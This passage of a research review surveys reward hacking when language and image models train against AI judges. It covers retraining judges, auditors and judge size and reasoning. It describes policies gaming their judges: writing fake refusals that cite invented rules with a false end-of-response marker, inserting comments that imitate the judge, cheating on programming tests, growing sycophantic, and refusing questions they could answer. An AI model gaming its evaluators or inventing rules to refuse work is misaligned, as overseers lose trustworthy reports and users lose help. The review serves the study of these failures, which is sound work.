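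Newer generators and judges have similar problems. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports that when FLUX.2-dev was trained on the paper's preference scorer alone, the score kept rising while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then declined. Even the best saved version was not clearly better than the untrained generator. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred it in 50.7% of comparisons, and GPT-5.4 in 41.7%. For a second generator, Ideogram-4, the figures were 26.6% and 28.5%.

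The developers then added a checklist of each prompt's requirements. This helped, but the generator sometimes drew extra objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. For a prompt about toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The developers added a second checklist to penalise unwanted additions when the prompt required strict adherence. With both checklists, the trained FLUX.2-dev won 64.2% of comparisons judged by Gemini.

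An audit of 205 failures of this improved version found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it replaced illustration styles with cinematic photorealism. For example, a prompt asking for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, images drifted towards animation instead, which suggests that the direction of the drift depends on the judge and the generator.

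The developers built a detector for each exploit. When a detector found its exploit in a picture, it cancelled any positive preference reward, but passing earned nothing extra. This version won 63.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.6% when passing the detectors earned its own reward. It was no better overall than the version without detectors, but it failed on different prompts, and averaging the two models' parameters raised the win rate to 66.0%. In blind votes by users, the averaged model rated 69 Elo points above the original generator, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Each setting was trained only once.

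### Missing backgrounds and written answers

Judges that check only whether a picture contains the right things encourage a different kind of shortcut. Black and colleagues found an early example when they trained a generator on prompts asking for a certain number of animals. The generator sometimes wrote something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and the judge, LLaVA, treated the text as evidence that there were six.

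Judges that read the text in an image reward legibility. *GDRO* (2026) shows that generators trained with Flow-GRPO against such a judge made the requested text larger, bolder and straighter, while other parts of the scene shrank or vanished. With GenEval as the judge, the pictures mostly turned into flat drawings with plain backgrounds and badly proportioned objects.

Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, found that a KL penalty largely preserved image quality. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, with and without the penalty. They measured image quality on a general set of prompts using DeQA, which was not part of the reward. The model scored 4.07 before training.

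| Reward | Task score before training | Task score, no penalty | Task score, penalty | Quality, no penalty | Quality, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

With the penalty, the generator had to train longer but reached almost the same task scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than stop training early, which was its main effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments with text.

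Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, disagree. In their experiments, which included the same generator, the penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at comparable rewards, the pictures showed similar shortcuts with or without it. Training on GenEval alone often led to missing backgrounds. Adding HPS as a second reward made the scenes richer and delayed the problem, but did not prevent it from returning with enough training.

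Liang and colleagues compared the pictures by eye, while Liu and colleagues relied on quality scores from four other models: DeQA, the LAION predictor, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. In Hong and colleagues' test, these four judges identified the clean picture only 42% to 68% of the time, so they could easily have missed distorted objects. Testing on general prompts may also have missed damage that was limited to GenEval's short requests. The large drop in quality without the penalty is still convincing, but the small difference with it doesn't prove that the pictures were intact. Liu and colleagues report that reward hacking still occurred for certain prompts.

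### Loss of variety

A generator can also learn to repeat one successful picture. When Clark and colleagues trained on the LAION predictor with the names of 45 common animals as prompts, the pictures improved at first but eventually became almost identical. HPS, PickScore and the LAION predictor each led to its own recognisable look. A generator trained on a mixture of the three sometimes drew detailed pictures even when the prompt called for a simple style.

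Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety by randomly disabling up to 95% of the judge's inputs or internal units during training, but the pictures still became alike. Rewarding differences between pictures made them more varied but overly stylised. The most effective way to limit overfitting to the judge in general was to scale back the parameter changes after training. This preserved the PickScore ratings of a generator trained on HPS better than a KL penalty or early stopping did.

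Clark and colleagues took the loss of variety as a sign of flaws in the judge. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that variety would be lost even with a perfect judge. If training maximises only the average score, the best strategy is to draw the highest-scoring picture for each prompt every time. Disabling parts of the judge doesn't help, because the altered judge still has a highest-scoring picture for each prompt.

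By this argument, repetition alone is not evidence of reward hacking, since every copy may deserve its score. A more accurate judge would not prevent repetition unless the reward also depended on variety or something kept the generator close to its starting point. In the Flow-GRPO experiment with PickScore, the generator trained without the KL penalty drew nearly identical pictures from different starting noise. Adding the penalty preserved variety with almost no loss in score.

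## The view that a stronger fixed judge is enough

A policy can exploit only the errors its judge makes, so one remedy is a judge that makes fewer. Developers can choose a larger model, let it reason before scoring, or show it a reference answer. If the policy then takes longer to find an exploit, it has more time to improve, and developers can stop training before its quality declines. They would not have to retrain the judge, run several at once or keep one hidden.

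### The case for strength

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained against larger judges declined more gradually. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar benefit in story writing. They trained policies against judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and rated the stories with a frozen 32-billion-parameter gold judge. With judges that answer without reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak Elo rating of 1488 under a judge of its own size, 1549 under an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1719 under a 14-billion-parameter one. Increasing the judge's size therefore still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy.

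*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* compares ordinary judges with a much stronger one and with one given the reference answer. The 7- or 8-billion-parameter policies answered factual questions from memory or said "I don't know", which earned half as much as a correct answer. The table shows their scores on new PopQA questions, where always abstaining would score 50 and answering everything correctly would score 100.

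| Judge | Qwen policy's score | Llama policy's score | Known capitals refused, Qwen | Known capitals refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, lenient | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reference answer | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns cover questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the policy had answered correctly before training. The strict judge accepted only the 35% of answers it was most confident about. The training data included 12 correct answers from the Llama policy about such capitals, and the judge rejected 11. The policy then refused to answer almost all such questions, although it still knew the answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered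 94% of the refused questions correctly.

The stronger judge and the reference answer both prevented this loss. Sonnet also helped decide which answers counted as correct, which may have favoured it slightly, but human annotators agreed with its grades 93% of the time. Little of these judges' knowledge transferred to the policies, and it corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. A strong judge's main advantage was teaching the policy when to abstain without teaching it to give up a category.

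### Larger judges that score without reasoning

Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges tested how much a stronger judge helps in open-ended tasks. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave scores from 0 to 9 to responses to a wide range of requests. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, and compared the training judge's scores with the gold judge's on 1,000 new requests.

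Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold score fell. With larger judges, the gold score generally peaked higher and fell later, but it fell even with the largest. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge with four strengths of KL penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the gold score still fell.

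Next, the researchers had the gold judge write a rubric for each request and gave it to the 14-billion-parameter judge. Before fine-tuning, the rubrics raised the smaller judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. After fine-tuning, they raised it from 87.8 to 89.7. Policies trained with this judge still learned to exploit it.

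### Judges that reason first

To make reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to copy the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

so a judge that missed by 3 points earned 0.89, and one that missed by 9 earned nothing. This second stage mainly reduced the number of malformed verdicts.

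Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges did very well by the gold standard, with scores that rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the smaller of these judges and found that it was generating refusals. The outputs cited a rule made up to forbid each request, such as a ban on writing essays when the request was for an essay. Then came a marker that falsely signalled the end of the response, followed by text praising the refusal as correct.

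The gold judge accepted these invented rules and gave the refusals high scores, even though its instructions already told it to treat any output written to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues revised the instructions several times to target this trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it. The policy had 8 billion parameters and learned the trick from a judge half its size, while the gold judge was 15 times the policy's size. The trick also earned high scores on an outside benchmark with a different judge.

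Training with judges that compare two responses led to a similar result. The policy trained with a reasoning judge scored well with the gold judge, partly by expanding the user's request with requirements that its own response met.

Liu and colleagues then varied how the judges had learned to reason and how much they wrote. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training and what happened during that training.

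| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
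| 8B, copied reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the long-reasoning judge |
| 4B, copied long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, copied long reasoning, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement with the gold judge poorly predicted the outcome. The 4-billion-parameter judge with copied reasoning agreed with the gold judge less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did, yet only the smaller one led to high gold scores. Judges that reasoned but had never seen the gold judge's reasoning led to the usual decline. Size also mattered, since a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that had copied the reasoning still led to a decline, though a less severe one than without reasoning.

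Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning can be critical. Another possible explanation is that by copying the gold judge's reasoning, a judge also copies its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one works on the other. The experiment can't rule this out, because the gold judge both taught the other judges and scored the results. The fake refusals show that high gold scores were not evidence of good responses, at least for the Llama policy.

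### A conflicting result on reasoning

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their judges chose the better of two stories, and at every judge size, those that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered directly. But policies trained with direct judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average difference was 126 Elo points. After their peak, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges.

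More judge training did not always produce a better policy, even when it improved the judge's test results. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of story pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

The conflict with Liu and colleagues may be smaller than it seems. The reasoning judges in the story experiment were trained with reinforcement learning alone, like the judges that led to reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' comparison. In both studies, the most successful judges also resembled the gold judge, which reasons before scoring in Liu and colleagues' study and answers directly in Raychev and colleagues' study. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance could explain part of the advantage they measured.

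Another model also compared the best stories from the two kinds of training in two of the settings. It preferred those from training with direct judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to show a difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy trained with a direct judge began with the same line, despite their high ratings. Both studies show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't determine how well it trains a policy, but neither establishes whether reasoning makes a judge safer.

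### Better judges on school mathematics

Checking solutions against known answers avoids relying on a gold judge, which can itself be fooled. Wang (2026) used this method in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* to compare 12 pairs of policy and judge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The two policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and initially solved 33% and 61% of the held-out problems. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from four model families. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

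For each pair, Wang set a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers, and then tracked how many wrong answers passed it. With F as the current false-positive rate and F₀ as the rate at the start, the depth of exploitation is

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

This value is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before and 1 if it accepts all of them. A judge's skill is the probability that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one before training. The table gives the results for the smaller policy.

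| Judge | Skill | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Depth of exploitation | Policy's accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
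| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

Across the 12 pairs, policies tended to exploit more skilled judges less deeply. The correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14, but the true uncertainty is larger because the pairs share policies and judges. The larger judge did better within each family, but size was a poor guide across families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

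Wang tested only general-purpose models, not ones fine-tuned as judges. The link between accuracy and safety may not hold for fine-tuned judges, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original but easier to exploit.

Even the best judge did not measurably improve either policy. Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pair, which is close to the sampling error. Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, but mostly because the policies became more consistent. When the smaller policy trained with Qwen2.5-3B, its randomly sampled answers became 13 points more accurate by step 50, while the accuracy of its most likely answers changed by only 0.4 points.

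To test whether the judges' scores had prevented improvement, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the known answers. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges' scores. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so it might not have improved with any judge in such short training.

The best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted a solution with an addition error, scoring it 0.82 out of 1. The problem asked for the total number of pictures drawn by three people. The larger policy correctly worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

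The wrong answers the judges accepted were generally fluent and no longer than the ones they rejected. In a sample of 220, the first mistake was most often a wrong approach to the problem (127 cases), followed by faulty arithmetic (54) and a misread quantity (28). Arithmetic mistakes were about as common with the strongest Qwen2.5 judge as with the weakest. Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but the mistakes in those answers weren't clearly different in kind.

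### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

If exploitation depends mainly on the judge's skill, a good judge could remain useful as policies improve. But if it depends on how much more skilled the judge is than the policy, developers would need a stronger judge for each new generation of policies, and there might be no stronger model to judge the best policies.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) favour the second account in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They mainly study whether an opponent can help the judge, but they also trained a policy without an opponent. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On difficult mathematics problems, the policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 66%, and soon passed it. As training continued, the policy's reward rose while its accuracy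 fell. It began to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost all its outputs contained them. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, reward hacking began sooner. This fits both accounts, because weakening a judge reduces both its skill and its lead over the policy.

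Wang tried to separate them by comparing pairs in which the more skilled judge had the smaller lead. The lead was calculated as

log(s / (1 − s)) − log(a / (1 − a))

where s is the judge's skill and a is the policy's starting accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and Qwen2.5-7B had a lead of 1.49 over the larger one. If the lead set the pace, the first pair should have held out at least as long. Instead, exploitation reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps in the first pair and 90 in the second. Another comparison of this kind gave the same result, with 19 steps for the pair with the larger lead and 37 for the other.

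These comparisons suggest that the judge's lead over the policy isn't the main factor, but the full set of 12 pairs doesn't settle the question. The time until exploitation correlated at 0.51 with the judge's skill and 0.15 with its lead, and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. For the depth of exploitation, the correlations were −0.69 and −0.30, and the difference between them was also uncertain. The two measures are hard to separate with only two policies, because the lead is a transformed version of the judge's skill minus a constant for each policy.

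The experiment also did not clearly test a judge weaker than its policy, the situation that concerns Kenton and colleagues. Wang added a judge with 0.6 billion parameters for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but it solved 58.5% of the problems, almost as many as the policy. Exploitation began at about the same time as with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. The smaller judge came from a different model family, which could have hidden an effect of size.

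Other experiments that vary the policy but keep the same judge have mixed results. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policy size barely affected where the peak fell. In the story experiment, with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smaller policies near the end of training. We would expect this order if the judge's lead over the policy mattered. But with a direct judge of the same size, the largest policy kept improving until about step 450.

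A larger judge gave no lasting protection against an equally large policy in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on their own verdicts about their answers to school mathematics problems, then measured how often the original version of each model accepted the wrong answers. The rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter judge was the strictest at the start and accepted the largest share at the end, but with only 128 problems, the differences between the final rates mean little.

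### Solving the problem before judging

Zhou also found that the procedure a judge follows can matter more than its size. After the policy's training, the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even when instructed to recalculate the result and reject anything uncertain. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, the rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases, so it had been able to solve the problems, but that answer had influenced its verdicts.

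There is a simple limit on the errors of a judge that works independently. It can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

This judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. Zhou then trained policies with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three repeated runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented exploitation, but the policies' accuracy at mathematics barely changed.

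A judge's strength matters here because writing a solution first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose among 16 candidate programs and measured how far their approval rate exceeded the share of chosen programs that passed the tests. Writing a solution first reduced this excess from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The limit on errors also requires an answer that can be checked for an exact match, so it doesn't apply to essays or medical advice.

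### Stopping in time

A judge that only delays exploitation would still be enough if developers knew when to stop training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, compared with a peak of 77.3% for training on the known answers. They point out that developers without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

A stopping point from an earlier run may not apply to the next one, as the different peaks in the story experiment show. Signs of exploitation are also an unreliable guide to when to stop. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs with AI judges, exploitation reached a depth of 0.3 before the accuracy of the training samples peaked, so stopping at that depth would have missed the peak. A stronger gold judge can also give the wrong signal. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold score rose fastest late in training, so a developer relying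 on it would have kept training while the policy learned to write fake refusals.

A strong judge can make the remaining exploitation harder to notice. When Wang's smaller policy trained with the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, its accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, which a quick check against a few known answers would have revealed. With the strongest judge, accuracy was still 33% after 150 steps, but the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted had risen from 47% to 58%. The stronger judge delayed and limited exploitation, but a developer looking at its scores would have thought the policy had improved.

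## The view that the judge must be retrained as the policy changes

Gao and colleagues blamed overoptimisation mainly on outputs unlike any in the judge's training data, and a policy produces more of these as it moves away from its starting point. If they are right, a stronger frozen judge only delays the problem, and developers should instead collect the policy's current outputs, label them, and retrain the judge on them before training the policy further.

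Learning a reward from human preferences goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai, Jones and colleagues were the first to repeat the whole cycle for language models, in 2022. Bai's group had found that their judge's scores were unreliable for the highest-scoring responses. They blamed a lack of training examples in that range, which the policy's responses reach if training works.

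### Retraining in rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested this cycle with a gold judge of 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges that supplied the reward had 70 or 160 million. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold judge picked the better response in each pair.
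3. A new judge learned from these choices, always starting from the same base model.
4. The policy trained against the new judge for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a very small KL penalty.

The researchers ran every variant with eight random seeds, except for one that had four.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200, and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, the gap between the two judges' scores had narrowed, and the gold score stayed positive even at large KL divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant.

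Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two judges' scores, which show part of the problem that the averages miss. Within each round, the distributions became more alike at first, then drifted apart as the policy moved further from its starting point. Retraining extends the range of outputs on which the judge is reliable, but with enough training the policy's outputs still fall outside that range.

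The researchers trained each new judge on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on the comparisons from all rounds, or on a sample of 1,000 drawn from all rounds. Training on all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The fourth judge then had 4,000 comparisons, so some of its advantage may have come from having more data. But judges trained on only the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first judge, which had just as many, so fresh comparisons help in themselves. Keeping the old data requires no extra labels, but it does require more computing, because over four rounds the judges process 10,000 comparisons per pass through the data instead of 4,000.

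The policy's starting point in each round also mattered, and returning to the original checkpoint was safest. When the policy instead continued from where it had stopped, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had become less varied, so later training had little to learn from. Starting from a mixture of the old and new parameters gave steady improvement but could not recover the runs that had gone badly wrong, so a better judge doesn't necessarily repair a policy that a worse one has damaged.

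Restarting the policy each round discards what it has learned. The final policy comes from a single training run against the fourth judge, and the earlier policies only produce examples for that judge. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the policy can improve.

These models are also very small. A policy with 410 million parameters is unlikely to learn anything as elaborate as the fake refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and larger policies might need more than three rounds before the gains level off.

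### Finding failures before the policy does

Retraining in rounds repairs the judge after the policy has exploited it, but developers can also look for failures in advance. Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge with examples of an exploit they already knew. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) instead use the judge to guide a search for unknown exploits, a method they call REFORM.

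To find a bad response that the judge overrates, they train a policy on human preferences with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each token, they take several likely continuations from this policy and mostly pick the one that the judge scores highest. To find a good response that the judge underrates, they use a policy trained on the correct preferences and pick low-scoring continuations. They keep a bad response only if the judge scores it above the original good one, and a good response only if the judge scores it below the original bad one. Then they train a new judge on the original data plus these corrected pairs.

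Pathmanathan and Huang did this for 5% of the pairs in two safety datasets, which added about 10% to the training data. They tested the judges on responses with padding, repeated harmful phrases, misspelled harmful words or harmful words in capitals. Except for capitals, these changes generally reduced the retrained judges' accuracy less than the original judges'. On unaltered responses, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. These drops amount to about three and nine of 512 examples and could be due to chance.

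Policies trained with the new judge were about as good as before or slightly better. However, the reinforcement learning runs used early stopping, so they give little evidence of how the judge would hold up in longer training. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the judge is robust in general, since a search may never produce every possible failure.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, let reinforcement learning do the searching. They train a policy, the hacker, to exploit a frozen judge. Meanwhile a small network, the auditor, learns to recognise exploits from the judge's internal activations. Apart from a KL penalty, the hacker's reward is

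judge's score + 0.5 log A

where A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. The hacker therefore earns most from exploits that the auditor misses, and the auditor learns from the hacker's latest outputs in turn. The auditor also keeps practising on up to 1,000 older exploits that it had failed to detect. When the researchers reduced this store to 250, the share of programs in which the final policy cheated on the tests rose from 18.4% to 25.0%. Old examples were valuable here too, as they were in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

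For the final training, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train a new policy with the reward

judge's score × A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3, depending on the task. In a test on high-scoring responses, the average value of A was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response at the first value keeps 79% of its score, and one at the second keeps 4%.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy rate measures how readily the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. For the fourth column, the researchers retrained the judge once on the hacker's outputs and used no auditor.

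| Measure | Before training | Frozen judge | Judge retrained once | Frozen judge and auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that cheat on the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

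Retraining the judge a single time reduced cheating considerably, but almost a third of the programs still cheated. Even with the auditor, cheating was nearly five times as common as before training. GPT-4 was used to identify the cheating programs, so the true rates may be higher if it missed some.

Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained judge is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the auditor works continuously. But the auditor is also frozen during the final training, so its advantage can't come from continued learning. One likely reason is that it had been trained against an opponent that kept changing. Another is that the judge's activations separated genuine responses from exploits even when their scores were the same. The auditor may also be harder to evade than Wong and colleagues' probe, which read the policy's own activations. Training can change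 those activations directly, but a policy can affect a frozen judge's activations only by changing what it writes.

Such a defence covers some exploits it wasn't trained on better than others. An auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced the average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, nearly as much as one trained on length did. But it reduced cheating on programming tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

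A new repair can also undo an old one. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a procedure in which developers test each repair against all the failures collected so far, then freeze the judge while it is in use.

### Updating the judge at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the judge and the policy together. The judge has 1.5 billion parameters and receives the reference answer to each mathematics problem. At every step, the policy generates 16 solutions to a problem, the judge scores them, and the policy learns from the scores with GRPO. Then the judge learns from a pair of solutions, one right and one wrong.

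The right one comes from the policy. A rule-based checker looks through its solutions, and the method picks one that the checker accepts. In a test, 345 of the 360 answers that this checker accepted were correct (96%), although it recognised only 63% of all correct answers. That makes it a poor judge but a good source of correct examples. To get the wrong solution, another language model rewrites the right one so that it ends in a wrong answer. The judge then learns to widen the gap between the two scores by minimising

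−log (1 / (1 + exp(R(wrong) − R(right))))

The table compares this method with a frozen copy of the same judge and with the rule-based checker alone. The figures are averages across five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Rule-based checker | 42.2% | 57.5% |
| Frozen judge | 24.8% | 29.2% |
| Judge updated at every step | 42.7% | 58.0% |

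(For Qwen with the frozen judge, the paper gives an average of 38.9%, but its five scores average 29.2%.)

Qwen's training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 with the frozen judge, and its accuracy collapsed, whereas the reward stayed at about 0.5 with the updated judge. The judge's accuracy on a standard test remained close to 89.7% throughout, so the test would have shown no benefit from the updates.

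The reason the updates worked is less clear. Hong and colleagues suggest that the judge adapts to the policy and closes off exploits before they accumulate. But the judge's examples of wrong solutions were rewritten correct ones, and it never trained on the policy's actual exploits. Perhaps it learned what the policy's current correct solutions looked like, or perhaps its scores changed too often for any one exploit to spread. In the second case, less frequent updates might not work.

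The judge also learns nothing from a problem if none of the 16 solutions passes the rule-based checker, because there is then no right example. This happens mostly on hard problems, the kind on which Lyu and colleagues saw exploits spread. The method depends on the rule-based checker for right examples, but the updated judge beat that checker by only about half a percentage point, so it adds little where the method can be used.

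*Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an attempt to bridge this gap. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, the model judges its own responses by comparing them in pairs, using rubrics, some of which are designed to prevent reward hacking. During training, the developers continuously update the judge on the model's responses to tasks with checkable answers, and they expect this to improve its judgement of open-ended work.

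*Kimi K2* credits this process with broad improvements, but its benchmark results are for the finished model and don't show how much the updates contributed. Some of the judge's biases may also never come up in checkable tasks. If it favours flattery in letters or stories, for example, correct labels for mathematics problems will probably do little to change that.

### Image judges trained as discriminators

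In image generation, a developer can keep a judge up to date without human labels by training it as a discriminator, which learns to tell a generator's pictures from a set of reference pictures. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined this idea with GRPO in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, after noticing that existing judges often gave low scores to high-quality pictures.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the judge and used another generator, Qwen-Image, to make eight reference pictures for each prompt. The judge stays unchanged as long as the references score higher on average than Stable Diffusion 3's pictures. When Stable Diffusion 3's pictures overtake the references, which they treat as a sign of reward hacking, the method retrains part of the judge to score the references high and Stable Diffusion 3's pictures low.

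People preferred the resulting pictures to those from Flow-GRPO with the same judge in 70.0% of comparisons. The paper calls this a rating of image quality in one place and of aesthetics in another.

The judge learns where a picture came from, which isn't the same as how good it is. If a picture appears with probability r among the references and g among the generator's outputs, the ideal discriminator gives it a score of

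r / (r + g)

A picture that is three times as likely among the references as among the generator's pictures scores 0.75, however good it looks. If the generator matched the references perfectly, every picture would score 0.5 and the reward would carry no information. The quality of the references therefore limits how far this reward can improve the generator. A generator that surpassed Qwen-Image would also trigger retraining, and the judge would learn to give its better pictures lower scores.

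A fixed rule, such as a test of whether the requested text is legible, can't be trained this way. For such rewards, Mao and colleagues added a second term that measures how closely each picture resembles a reference. In another version, they built a judge on DINO, a general-purpose vision model. They kept DINO frozen and trained only a small classifier on top, which scores the whole picture and randomly selected patches. When comparing aesthetics, people preferred the resulting pictures to the original generator's 72.4% of the time.

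### Whether repair ever ends

When Lyu and colleagues blocked an exploit, their policies soon found another. This cycle could continue indefinitely, and four rounds of retraining the judge are too few to rule that out. Research on the board game Go provides a longer record of attack and repair.

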